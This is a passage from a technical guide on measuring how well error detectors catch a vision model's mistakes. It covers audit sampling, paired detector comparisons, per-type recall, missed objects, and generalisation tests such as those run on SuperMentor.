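If the second model finds proportionally more errors in the full set than in the audit, the audit probably contained too few errors, so the estimate goes up by an amount that depends on *λ*. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any *λ* fixed in advance, even when the model's labels are biased, because a constant bias affects *g* and *g*ₐ equally.

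Suppose a vision-language model labels 342 of the 9,000 unflagged outputs (3.8%) as wrong. In the audit sample, it labels 18 outputs (3.6%) as wrong, including 10 of the 13 real errors. With *λ* = 0.5, the estimated share of unflagged outputs that are wrong is 2.7%, which means 243 missed errors and a recall of 70%. The interval for recall narrows to 61–77%, with no extra work for the reviewers.

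This assumes a very good second model, one that finds most of the errors the detector missed. A model that overlooks the same errors as the detector would help much less, and could even do harm. If the model labeled a random 3.6% of outputs as wrong and the team used *λ* = 1, the variance of the estimate would more than double. *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns against adding any available machine labels in the belief that they cannot hurt. A team can plan an audit with the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which reduce to the ordinary ones when the second model is uninformative.

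*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines these cheap labels with active testing. The researchers tested a simple classifier that used image features from CLIP on two image datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and took the cheap labels from a larger version of CLIP. They ran 1,000 trials with 500 true labels each to measure how closely each method estimated the classifier's average loss.

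Plain active testing did worse than random sampling on both collections, probably because its surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The combined method did better than random sampling, except on Tiny-ImageNet with *λ* = 1, where the two were about equal. The researchers did not test an error detector, but the method also works when applied only to unflagged outputs, with a loss of 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. A simple random sample is the safer choice for a first audit because it doesn't require a surrogate or a choice of *λ*.

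### Comparing two detectors on the same images

Two detectors should be compared on the same images, because some errors are easier to catch than others. Suppose the original detector in the running example is A, and a second detector, B, also flags 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs.

| | Caught by B | Missed by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by A | 532 | 28 | 560 |
| Missed by A | 60 | 180 | 240 |
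| Total | 592 | 208 | 800 |

B has a recall of 74%, four points higher than A. If the two figures came from separate sets of 800 errors, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.4 to 8.4 points, and the detectors might be equally good. On the same images, the 712 errors that both caught or both missed say nothing about which is better. Only the 28 and the 60 matter. The standard error of the difference is

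$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of errors that only one detector caught and *n* is the number of all errors. This gives an interval of 1.7 to 6.3 points, so B is very probably better on images like these.

For AUROC, AUGRC and other measures without a simple formula, evaluators can use a paired bootstrap. They draw 10,000 images from the test set with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then calculate the measure for both detectors on this sample and record the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large comparison of ways to calculate intervals, found this percentile method the most robust. The "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the percentiles around the original estimate, was almost always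 the least reliable.

If reviewers check every output that either detector flags in use, they can tell which detector has the higher recall without an audit. They will find that A caught 560 errors and B caught 592. Both detectors face the same total number of errors, so B's recall is 5.7% higher than A's in relative terms, however many errors both missed. Reviewers need an audit only to estimate the recall figures themselves, and it can leave out every output that either detector flagged.

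The comparison fails if reviewers check only A's flags, as may happen when A is already in use and B is a proposed replacement. They would then know of 560 errors. A caught all of them and B caught 532, so B would appear worse even though it is the better detector.

### Video frames and other related images

All these intervals for test sets assume that the images are independent. Neighbouring frames of a video are not, because a detector that misses an error in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Suppose the 800 errors came from 80 videos with ten errors each, and the correlation between the detector's verdicts on two errors from the same video was 0.5. The variance of the estimated recall would be 5.5 times as large as for independent images (1 + 9 × 0.5). The 800 errors would give an estimate only as precise as one from about 145 independent errors, and the margin of error on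 a recall of 70% would grow from about 3 percentage points to more than 7.

The bootstrap can allow for this by drawing whole videos instead of frames. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a study of medical image segmentation, did this to check its results on 681 colonoscopy images grouped into 273 video sequences. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) similarly drew whole patients, because images of the same patient share anatomy.

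A random audit of single frames gives a valid interval for the number of missed errors in the batch they came from, because the only uncertainty is which frames were selected. But if the batch contains only a few videos, even checking every frame would be weak evidence about the detector's recall on new videos.

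## Measuring recall separately for each type of error

Overall recall averages over all the errors in a test set, so a detector can score fairly well and still miss nearly every error of one type. Suppose reviewers sort the 800 errors of the running example into three types.

| Type of error | Errors | Caught | Missed | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion of similar classes | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 87–92% |
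| Blurred or small object | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 43–57% |
| Rare class | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 6–17% |
| All | 800 | 560 | 240 | 70% | 67–73% |

Rare classes account for an eighth of the errors but more than a third of the missed ones. The overall figure hides this because it weights each type by its share of the errors. With *w*ₖ as the share of type *k* and *r*ₖ as its recall,

$$\text{overall recall} = \sum_k w_k r_k = 0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.125 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

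Macro recall, the unweighted mean of the three recalls, is 50%. It drops sharply when a detector fails on a type with few errors, but it also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the errors. If the reviewers had split the confusions of similar classes into five smaller types, each with a recall of 90%, macro recall would have been 73%.

A detector can have higher overall and macro recall than another but be worse at catching the errors a team cares about. Detector B from the earlier comparison catches 592 of the same 800 errors. Suppose 490 of these are confusions of similar classes, 98 are on blurred or small objects and 4 are on rare classes. B's overall recall (74%) is then higher than the original detector's, and its macro recall (50.3%) is very slightly higher, but the original catches 10 errors on rare classes and B catches only 4. This gap could be due to chance, but a team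 that cares about rare classes should look into it before switching to B.

Recall by type also helps predict how a detector will do on a different mix of errors. If new images add 400 errors on rare classes to the original 800, the detector will catch about 40 of them. Its overall recall will fall from 70% to 50%, even though its recall on each type hasn't changed.

Recall estimates are uncertain for types with few errors. If the detector catches 10 errors out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, which is narrow enough to show that the detector is bad at rare classes. If it catches 1 out of 10, the interval runs from 2% to 40%. An evaluator who wants a margin of 5 points and can't estimate the recall in advance should assume 50%, which requires 384 errors of that type. Errors on rare classes make up 1% of the outputs in the running example, so a random test set would need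 about 38,000 images to include that many.

Collecting extra images of rare classes is cheaper. This doesn't bias the recall for errors on those classes, as long as the extra images resemble those the base model will be used on. It does change the mix of errors, so to get the overall recall, the evaluator has to use each error type's natural share in the formula above.

Reviewers can also split the errors found in an audit sample by type. The 13 errors in the earlier audit of 500 unflagged outputs might consist of 3 confusions of similar classes, 5 errors on blurred or small objects and 5 on rare classes. Scaling these counts up to all 9,000 unflagged outputs gives a recall of 89% (interval 74–96%) for similar classes, 53% (32–72%) for blurred or small objects and 10% (5–21%) for rare classes. The detector therefore catches a much smaller share of errors on rare classes than of confusions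 between similar ones, but the interval for blurred or small objects is too wide to be very useful.

### Why a false alarm has no error type

The evaluator can't compute the detector's precision for a single type of error, such as confusions of similar classes. The 440 false alarms are correct outputs, so they can't be divided among the three error types. Precision can only be split by a property that both correct and wrong outputs have, such as the class the base model predicted or the condition of the image.

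For example, suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 images are blurred or show a small object, and the detector flags 250 of these.

| | Blurred or small | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors | 200 | 600 |
| Errors caught | 100 | 460 |
| False alarms | 150 | 290 |
| Detection recall | 50% | 77% |
| Detection precision | 40% | 61% |
| False alarm rate | 19% | 3.5% |

The detector does worse on the poor images by all three measures. Lowering the threshold for those images alone would catch more of their errors, but it would also raise their false alarm rate, which is already more than five times the rate for the other images.

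Some detectors also name the type of error they suspect. The evaluator can then calculate precision for each type, but has to decide whether to count a flag on a real error as correct when the named type is wrong. Suppose a detector labels 60 flags "rare class", of which 10 are on rare-class errors, 20 on other errors and 30 on correct outputs. Its precision for "rare class" is 50% if any error counts and 17% if the type has to be right.

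AUROC requires a similar choice about which outputs to compare the errors with. In their study of models that locate objects, Cui and colleagues compare each type of error with the correct answers and leave the other errors out. When they instead compared boxes on the wrong object with all other answers, their detector's AUROC fell from 0.829 to 0.805. Leaving the other errors out is better for a detector meant to find every type of error, because including them penalizes the detector for correctly ranking them highly.

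### Ways to define the types

Errors are easiest to classify by where the image came from. Ma and colleagues, for example, separate errors on ordinary, corrupted and attacked images. The evaluator made the alterations, and so already knows which type each error belongs to. But the alteration doesn't always cause the error. Ma and colleagues count every corrupted image that CLIP gets wrong as a corruption error, though CLIP would have got some of them wrong without the corruption. An evaluator could identify these by also running the base model on the original images. This scheme also puts all errors on ordinary images into one type, which may be the type users most want divided.

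Errors can also be grouped by how the output differs from the reference. TIDE, a widely used tool for analysing object detection models, distinguishes the five kinds of wrong box described earlier, such as duplicates and boxes with the wrong class, and adds missed objects as a sixth type. A program can assign these types without human judgement, though the result depends on the IoU cut-offs. Cui and colleagues divide wrong boxes into three bands by IoU: wrong object (below 0.1), partial overlap (0.1 to 0.3) and wrong extent (0.3 to 0.5). These names are approximate, since only about 73% of the "wrong object" boxes closely matched another annotated object. On test items with rechecked labels, about a third of the wrong-object errors fell on faulty annotations, so some of those boxes may have been right.

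Sorting errors by cause takes more work, because the evaluator has to run further tests on the base model. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) did this in three steps for questions that require both sight and knowledge, such as where the insect in a photograph is native to.

1. They asked the model whether the picture showed the right insect and, in separate questions, whether it showed each of three others. A model that got any of these wrong had failed to recognize the insect. (Random guessing would pass this test only one time in 16.)
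2. If the model recognized the insect but gave a wrong answer to the original question, they asked again with the insect's name in the question. A correct answer now meant that the model had the fact but could not recall it from the picture.
3. If the answer was still wrong, they classed the fact as unknown to the model.

The researchers created errors caused by poor images by gradually degrading pictures that the model recognized until it no longer did. Unlike the corruption errors of Ma and colleagues, these errors are due to the degradation. Apart from these artificial errors, unknown facts were the largest group for most of the four models. On questions about plants and animals, unknown facts made up 51% to 64% of all cases, compared with 6% to 26% for failures of recognition and 13% to 21% for failures of recall.

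Vo and colleagues then trained probes to predict the result of each step from the model's hidden states before it answered. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve. A random order scored about 30% on this measure in both rows of the table.

| Task | Hidden state at the end of the image | Hidden states at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Tell degraded pictures from unknown objects | 97% | 66% |
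| Predict a correct answer about a recognized object | 36% | 63% |

A detector that reads only one part of the model can be very good at catching one type of error and close to chance on another. The model's own confidence scored 30% on the second task, no better than a random order. None of the probes was much better than chance at telling unknown facts from facts the model could not recall.

Vo and colleagues warn that their labels describe how a model behaved in certain tests and may not give the cause of an error. For example, a model may recognize an insect well enough to pass the yes-or-no test but not well enough to answer the question. An error's type also depends on the model, since one model may have learned a fact that another hasn't. The same photograph may therefore fall under different types when an evaluator compares two base models.

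A program can also search for types of error that nobody thought of. It converts each image the model got wrong into a list of features, groups images with similar features, and calculates the detector's recall in each group. People then try to work out what the images in the groups with the lowest recall have in common. The final measurement has to use new errors, because some groups will have low measured recall by chance. If a detector had a true recall of 70% in each of 20 groups, and each group contained 30 errors, the lowest measured recall would typically be about 54%.

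Any list drawn up in advance may be incomplete, so it should include an "other" category. Suppose the reviewers in the running example had listed only confusions of similar classes and errors on blurred or small objects. If they had forced the 100 rare-class errors into the first of these, its recall would have been 460 out of 600, or 77%, and nobody would have noticed the gap. With an "other" category, those 100 errors would have stood out with a recall of 10%. A large "other" category or one with low recall means that the list needs another type. (It can't show how a detector will do on errors that are absent from the test set, or on types it never met in training.)

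Some errors, such as a mistake on a blurred picture of a rare animal, fit two types. The reviewers need a rule for these cases before they start, and they should assign the types without seeing which outputs the detector flagged.

### A gain on one type at the expense of others

Cui and colleagues wanted to catch bounding boxes around the wrong object because some uses can tolerate a loose box but not this error. A robot's gripper may still pick up a cup if the bounding box around it is slightly too large, but not if the box is around the plate next to it.

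The SPRED detector adds two scores. One comes from a probe that estimates how much the model's box would change if the image were shifted or the model answered again. The other, called the residual, comes from a linear map that predicts a rough box from the model's hidden state just before it writes its answer. The residual is one minus the IoU of the rough box and the written box, so it is high when the two overlap little. Fitting the probe and the map requires no labelled boxes.

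Cui and colleagues tested six models on 1,200 descriptions of objects in photographs and sent the most suspicious fifth of each model's answers for review. The table gives recall averaged over the models.

| | All errors | Wrong-object errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 20% |
| Probe alone | 51.8% | 50.5% |
| Probe and residual (SPRED) | 52.4% | 60.7% |

Judging by overall recall, the residual did almost nothing. But it raised recall for wrong-object errors by ten points. Counted over all six models, SPRED caught 42 more wrong-object errors than the probe alone and 41 fewer errors of other types. (For LLaVA-1.5-7B, which got 457 answers wrong, the review budget alone limited recall to 53%.)

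AUROC by type gives the same picture.

| | Wrong object | Partial overlap | Wrong extent | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0.788 | 0.824 | 0.768 | 0.789 |
| Residual alone | 0.808 | 0.642 | 0.602 | 0.695 |
| Probe and residual | 0.829 | 0.806 | 0.752 | 0.796 |

The residual is poor at identifying boxes that are on the right object but badly drawn, presumably because its own rough box is too inaccurate to reveal a small misplacement. Adding the residual therefore moves some of those errors down the ranking and out of the top fifth that reviewers see.

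Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how harmful each type of error is. If a wrong-object error is *c* times as harmful as any other error, catching 42 more wrong-object errors and 41 fewer of the others is a net gain when 42*c* is greater than 41, or when *c* is above 0.98. Cui and colleagues put the break-even point at about 0.86. They averaged the results of the six models, which gives InternVL2.5-8B-MPO's 127 errors as much weight as LLaVA's 457. By either calculation, SPRED is the better choice when wrong-object errors are clearly more harmful. If all errors are equally harmful, its recall is only 0.6 points higher, and the interval for the corresponding difference in AUROC (0.007) includes zero.

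The recall figures call for some caution because Cui and colleagues compared the recall of SPRED and its probe, and calculated the cost ratio, only after scoring this test set. They also did not correct for the number of such comparisons. They had chosen their main measure, AUROC for wrong-object errors, beforehand, and adding the residual improved all fifteen of the scores they tried it with. An average over all fifteen scores, which they do not mark as post hoc, shows a similar rise in recall for wrong-object errors, from 46.9% to 57.5%.

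The gain also varied between models. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, SPRED caught 52 of 76 wrong-object errors, compared with 39 for the probe, but on Qwen2.5-VL-7B it caught only one more than the probe. All the photographs in these tests came from the COCO collection. On small targets in two other collections, adding the residual lowered AUROC for all errors by 0.032.

A detector's gain shows up in the overall figure when mistakes are defined as the type of error it detects well. Cui and colleagues asked three of the models to mark a point instead of drawing a box, so that only the choice of object mattered. Adding the residual then raised AUROC for all errors by 0.035, again in a post hoc analysis.

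### High accuracy with low macro recall

FailSAE, the detector by Ma and colleagues, predicts the type of error as well as whether there is one. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents CLIP's hidden states with 49,152 features, few of which are active for any one image. A small classifier takes the 300 most active features and assigns CLIP's output to one of four classes: correct, or an error on an ordinary, corrupted or attacked image.

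| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, four classes | 88.0% | 76.3% | 73.0% |
| Macro recall, four classes | 66.3% | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy, correct or wrong | 92.4% | 82.9% | 80.5% |
| AUROC, correct or wrong | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy is almost 22 points higher than macro recall, probably because CLIP gets most of these images right, so the correct outputs dominate the accuracy figure. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy falls by 15 points while macro recall rises slightly. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between detectors. On CIFAR-10, FailSAE beat Han and Zhang's network by 1.6 points in accuracy and 3.6 points in macro recall.

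Even the macro recall of 66.3% overstates how well FailSAE recognizes errors, because "correct" is one of the four classes in the average. If FailSAE recognizes 95% of the correct outputs, its average recall on the three error types must be (4 × 66.3 − 95)/3, or about 57%. The three recalls might all be close to 57%, or they might be 80%, 80% and 10%. Ma and colleagues report only the average in their main results, so a reader can't tell whether FailSAE nearly always misses one type of error.

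Macro recall here also requires the detector to identify the type of error correctly. If FailSAE detects an error on a blurred photograph but labels it as an ordinary error, it counts as a miss. The gap between the two accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 suggests that this happened with about 4.4% of all outputs, assuming that both figures come from the same predictions. The type matters when it determines what the system does next, such as masking the part of an image that seems to be under attack. It matters much less if the system only sends flagged outputs to a reviewer.

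A four-by-four table with the actual class in the rows and the assigned class in the columns would let readers work out how many errors of each type the detector flagged as an error of any type, and how many it assigned to the correct type.

### Missed objects

When a vision model overlooks an object, there is no box for the error detector to flag, so counting overlooked objects as mistakes lowers recall. In the earlier invented example, the error detector caught 70 of an object detection model's 100 wrong boxes. If the model had also overlooked 50 objects, recall over all its mistakes would be 70 out of 150, or 47%.

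Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, built an alarm for traffic signs that a model had missed. They noticed that the model's internal layers often respond strongly where it misses a sign. Their alarm finds such regions outside the reported boxes, and a small classifier decides whether each one contains a missed sign. They trained both the sign model and the alarm on Belgian images, then tested them on other Belgian images and on German ones, with rain and fog added by software. The table gives the alarm's precision at a recall of 80%.

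| Weather | Belgian images | German images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| Rain | 89.1% | 83.0% |
| Fog | 76.5% | 79.3% |

The sign model missed 25% of the Belgian signs in clear weather, 50% in rain and 60% in fog. Lowering its confidence threshold would be a simpler remedy, since it would then report more signs, but to bring the miss rate back down to 25% in rain or fog, it would have had to report every candidate box, however doubtful.

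The fall in precision in fog is more serious than it looks, because the model makes more errors in fog, which should raise precision. Of 100 signs in clear weather, the model misses 25, and the alarm catches 20 of these with about 2 false alarms. Of 100 signs in fog, the model misses 60, and the alarm catches 48 of these with about 15 false alarms. Recall is 80% in both conditions, but the alarm fails to catch 12 missed signs in fog, compared with 5 in clear weather.

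These counts are valid only if every missed sign produces a strong response somewhere. Rahman and colleagues calculate recall only over the regions the alarm examines, which excludes missed signs that leave no trace in the chosen layer. If a tenth of the missed signs left no trace, the real recall would be 72%. An evaluator can avoid this problem by dividing the number of signs the alarm recovers by the total number the model missed.

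Flagging the whole image avoids the search for regions. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann and Holzbach (2026) use a monitor that compares the internal features of an object detection model with those of a general-purpose image model and flags the image when the two disagree. The object detection model found 64.3% of the people in COCO images, and 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, at a false positive rate of 5%.

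Those two percentages are the base model's recall, and they don't measure what share of the missed people were in rejected images. But they do imply that at least 24% of all the people were in rejected images. Of every 1,000 people, the base model finds 643. Even if all 643 are in accepted images, where its recall is 84.5%, those images contain at most 643/0.845, or 761 people. The other 239 or more must be in images the monitor rejected. Reporting the share of images rejected and the share of missed people in them would make such a result easier to judge.

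In video, a monitor can also use earlier frames. *TRIM* (2026) describes such a monitor for models that find objects in three dimensions from laser scans of a street. The monitor tracks summary statistics of the model's internal activity across frames to detect current and imminent misses. It distinguished failures better than an otherwise identical monitor that used single frames.

Several views of one scene can reveal how often a model misses each kind of object, without any labels. *MetaCOG* (Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues, 2021) relies on the fact that objects in a still room do not vanish. If a model reports a chair in 12 of the 20 frames in which it should be visible, it has probably missed the chair eight times. The program works out which objects are in the room and, at the same time, how often the model misses each kind or reports one that isn't there.

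They tested it with three object detection models in simulated rooms, using 50 videos for learning and 50 for testing. The estimated rates of missed and invented objects correlated with the true rates at 0.88. Correcting the models' output raised accuracy on the test videos from 54% to 72% for one model, from 69% to 76% for another and from 16% to 32% for the third. For the third model, a version of the method with fixed rates reached 31%, so learning the rates made little difference.

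Berke and colleagues' method requires the camera's position in every frame and assumes that nothing in the room moves. It also depends on the model detecting each object at least some of the time. If the model misses a chair from every angle, there are no reports of that chair to compare, so the estimated miss rate for chairs will be too low.

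## Testing on errors the detector was not trained on

Evaluators can measure recall only on the types of error they have collected, and the detector has usually been trained on the same types. In use, the base model will also make types of error that nobody collected, and high recall on familiar types is only weak evidence that the detector will catch them.

One reason for this test is that a detector can learn features that merely accompany the mistakes in its training data. Suppose a developer trains a detector on 1,000 clean photographs, of which the base model gets 50 wrong, and 1,000 photographs with added noise, of which it gets 600 wrong. A detector that flags every noisy image and no clean one catches 600 of the 650 errors, a recall of 92%, at a false alarm rate of 30%. But it has only learned to recognise noise, so it would miss every error the base model makes on blurred photographs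 without noise.

Scoring the noisy images separately exposes this shortcut. The detector flags all 1,000 of them, so its recall and false alarm rate within that group are both 100%, and its balanced accuracy is 50%. This check can miss subtler marks. If an attack leaves a faint pattern that is stronger in the images where the attack succeeds, a detector that responds to the pattern will do well on attacked images and may still fail on all others.

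### Leaving out one type at a time

The direct test is to withhold a type of error from the detector until the evaluation.

1. Remove one type from the training and calibration data. If the condition of the image defines the type, as with blur, remove the correct outputs on blurred images too.
2. Train the detector on the remaining types and set its threshold without the missing one.
3. Measure recall and the false alarm rate on the missing type, using photographs that do not appear in the training data in any version.
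4. Repeat for every type, and compare each result with that of a detector that trained on all types and the same total number of images.

For types that have no correct outputs of their own, such as confusion of similar classes, the test gives only recall.

Training the detector on one type of error at a time also helps, because the results show which types resemble each other. The table gives invented results for three types, with recall first and the false alarm rate second.

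| Training images | Tested on noise | Tested on blur | Tested on darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 80% / 10% | 30% / 5% | 85% / 70% |
| Blur only | 25% / 5% | 75% / 10% | 40% / 15% |
| Darkness only | 30% / 25% | 45% / 15% | 80% / 10% |
| The two other types | 35% / 10% | 50% / 12% | 82% / 60% |
| All three types | 78% / 10% | 74% / 10% | 79% / 10% |

In the leave-one-out test (fourth row), recall on noise falls from 78% to 35% when the detector has never trained on noise. Recall on darkness rises slightly, which would look like a success if reported alone, but the false alarm rate jumps from 10% to 60%, so the detector is flagging most dark images whether or not the output is wrong.

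A high false alarm rate on a new type of image can mean that the detector can't distinguish the vision model's mistakes from its correct outputs, or that all the detector's suspicion scores have risen. Calculating AUROC on only the new type distinguishes the two cases. If AUROC is still high, a new threshold will fix the problem, though setting one requires labelled images of that type.

The test is harder the more the left-out error type differs from those in the training data. If the training data contain three kinds of blur, testing on a fourth shows little about how the detector handles unfamiliar errors, so the evaluator should leave all blur out of training.

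### SuperMentor

Han and Zhang studied in detail how the choice of training errors affects a detector. For each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they used two frozen classifiers as base models, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The detector, which they call a mentor, receives only the image. They used the nine image sources and the 70/30 split by original photograph described earlier. Four of the sources are attacks that use the classifier's parameters to find a small change to the image that fools it.

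They trained a separate detector on each source, then averaged its balanced accuracy across all nine sources. With two detector designs and three training runs for each combination, they trained 324 detectors in total. The table gives the averages for ViT detectors that checked the ResNet-50.

| Training source | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 65.7% | 61.8% | 73.3% |
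| Speckle noise | 67.9% | 68.7% | 73.9% |
| Blur | 62.7% | 65.0% | 73.9% |
| Spatter | 66.6% | 66.4% | 73.4% |
| Saturation | 65.9% | 65.8% | 73.2% |
| PGD attack | 71.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% |
| CW attack | 69.5% | 66.4% | 74.0% |
| Jitter attack | 71.7% | 67.2% | 74.9% |
| PIFGSM attack | 78.0% | 73.6% | 77.0% |

Training on attacked images gave the best results overall. Han and Zhang argue that a small attack pushes a photograph just across the line where the classifier changes its answer, so the detector can learn from attacked images where that line is. On CIFAR-100, however, training on images with speckle noise worked better than training on three of the four attacks, so most of the advantage there comes from the fourth, PIFGSM, which alters the image in patches.

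The number of errors may also have contributed. The ResNet-50 gets about 3% of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong, so a detector trained on ordinary images has only about 210 errors to learn from, compared with more than 8,000 on ImageNet. On both CIFAR collections, PIFGSM training was 12 points better than training on ordinary images, but on ImageNet it was less than 4 points better.

But more errors did not always help. The accuracy of detectors trained on PIFGSM images from CIFAR-10 fell from 78.0% with the mildest distortion to 51.7% with the strongest, close to chance. Han and Zhang attribute the fall to the greater distance from the line between classes. Strong distortion also leaves few correct outputs to learn from, which could contribute to the fall.

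They used these findings to design SuperMentor, a ViT trained only on PIFGSM images in which no colour value changed by more than one step in 255. It has two branches. One predicts whether the classifier is right, and the other learns to copy the classifier's raw scores for every class. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two branches' losses:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{verdict}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{copy}}, \qquad \alpha = \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^q$$

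Here *n* is the current pass through the training data, *N* is the total number of passes and *q* is a constant, so the weight moves from copying to the verdict as training goes on. Without the copying, average accuracy fell from 78.0% to 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.0% to 71.9% on ImageNet. A right-or-wrong label contains much less information about an image than the classifier's scores for all the classes.

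SuperMentor had a higher average balanced accuracy than every baseline on ImageNet images with several strengths of distortion. At the mildest strength, it averaged 77.0% for the ResNet-50, compared with 74.7% for the best baseline, a cut-off on the softmax confidence.

### Which types were really new

Han and Zhang conclude that SuperMentor can predict the classifier's errors whatever their source. Of the nine sources, it was trained on only one, the PIFGSM attack. Three of the other eight are attacks that work on the same principle as PIFGSM, so the five sources that involve no attack are a better test of the conclusion.

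The next table separates them, using ImageNet results at the mildest strength of each distortion. The softmax baseline flags any output with confidence below 0.7. The figures for groups of sources are averages calculated for this report.

| Test images | SuperMentor on ResNet-50 | Softmax on ResNet-50 | SuperMentor on ViT | Softmax on ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIFGSM attack (used in training) | 72.3% | 69.4% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
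| Three other attacks | 80.4% | 72.1% | 75.7% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary images | 78.9% | 77.3% | 72.7% | 78.5% |
| Four corruptions | 75.0% | 77.3% | 71.6% | 78.0% |

SuperMentor's advantage over softmax on the corrupted and attacked images comes entirely from the attacked ones. On corrupted images, softmax did better for both classifiers, and it requires no detector training. SuperMentor still generalized to corruptions it was not trained on, since its scores there are far above 50%. On ordinary images, SuperMentor was slightly better than softmax for the ResNet-50 and almost six points worse for the ViT.

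The average over nine sources hides this because four of the nine are attacks, which gives attacks a weight of 44%. SuperMentor beats softmax on the ResNet-50 only if attacks have a weight above about 18%, and on the ViT only above about 36%. Few users of an ordinary photo classifier would expect that many attacks. The comparison favours softmax in one respect, because its cut-off of 0.7 was the best of three on these same test images. With a cut-off of 0.9, softmax scored only 53.8% on the ViT. Using AUROC would have removed the effect of the cut-off.

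The average can also hide a near-total failure on one type of image. Han and Zhang repeated the test on tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer, and SuperMentor averaged 81.8%, compared with 76.5% for the best baseline. With speckle noise it scored 64.1%, while softmax with a cut-off of 0.9 scored 78.5%. On images with altered saturation it scored 56.9%, not far above chance. Slides from another laboratory may well have different colours, so a hospital would particularly need to know the saturation score.

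The paper also tests SuperMentor on five other image collections. The detector scored between 69.6% and 71.0% on three sets of photographs with swapped backgrounds, and about 62% on both artistic pictures and sketches. The paper compares these scores only with chance, so it is unclear whether softmax would have done better.

Training on ordinary, corrupted and attacked images together worked slightly better than training on attacks alone, and is the sensible choice for a detector about to go into use. Developers can use the leave-one-out versions to estimate how well the detector will handle data they failed to collect.

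### Checking a different base model

A new base model is another source of unfamiliar errors. Han and Zhang tested each detector on the classifier it had not been trained on. The right comparison is with a detector trained on that classifier's own errors. The table shows this comparison for ViT detectors trained on PIFGSM images.

| Collection | Classifier checked | Trained on its own errors | Trained on the other classifier's errors |
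|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 78.0% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 73.6% | 68.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 72.1% |
| ImageNet | ViT | 73.3% | 72.9% |

The loss is about five points for the ResNet-50 and between 0.4 and 3 points for the ViT. A team that replaces its classifier may therefore get useful results from the old detector while it collects the new classifier's errors. But both classifiers were trained on the same images, so the experiment doesn't show how well a detector transfers to a classifier with different training data.

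SuperMentor receives only the image, so it must give the same verdict whichever classifier labelled that image. If one classifier is right and the other wrong, the verdict is correct for exactly one of them. On such images, the detector's accuracy averaged over the two classifiers is 50%, whatever it has learned. Its good transfer therefore comes from images that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. Han and Zhang likewise infer that the two make similar errors.

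An evaluator can test whether the score from a detector that reads the base model's internal state reflects anything about the model beyond the difficulty of the image. The evaluator takes only items that one model gets right and another gets wrong, and counts how often the model that erred has the higher suspicion score. Cui and colleagues did this in a post hoc analysis of the residual, their measure of disagreement between a model's written box and the box predicted from its hidden state. The residual was higher for the model that had boxed the wrong object in 60.8% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They conclude that most of the signal concerns the item, but some concerns the model.

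### Errors that two models share

When the checker is itself a vision model, it may make the same mistakes as the base model. Han and Zhang argue that SuperMentor's weaknesses do not overlap with the classifier's, and support this with heat maps of the image regions each network relies on, which are very different in some examples. But SuperMentor learned from the same collection of images and was trained to copy the classifier's scores. A few heat maps can't establish how often the two networks fail together, so the evaluator has to count shared errors.

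Suppose a second model labels the 10,000 images of the running example and also gets 800 wrong.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 8,800 | 400 | 9,200 |
| Base model wrong | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

If the errors were independent, the second model would mislabel 8% of the 800 images that the base model mislabels, or 64. Here it mislabels 400 of them. If it gives the same wrong label as the base model on 300 of these, a detector that flags an output whenever the two labels differ catches 500 of the 800 errors, a recall of 62.5%, and raises 400 false alarms. With independent errors, its recall would be at least 92%.

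Researchers often express the overlap as a correlation. If the models have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and both are wrong on a share *s* of the images, then

$$\rho = \frac{s - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

In the example, *ρ* is (0.04 − 0.0064)/0.0736, or 0.46. When both models have the same error rate *e*, the second model is wrong on a fraction *e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*) of the first model's errors, which is 50% here.

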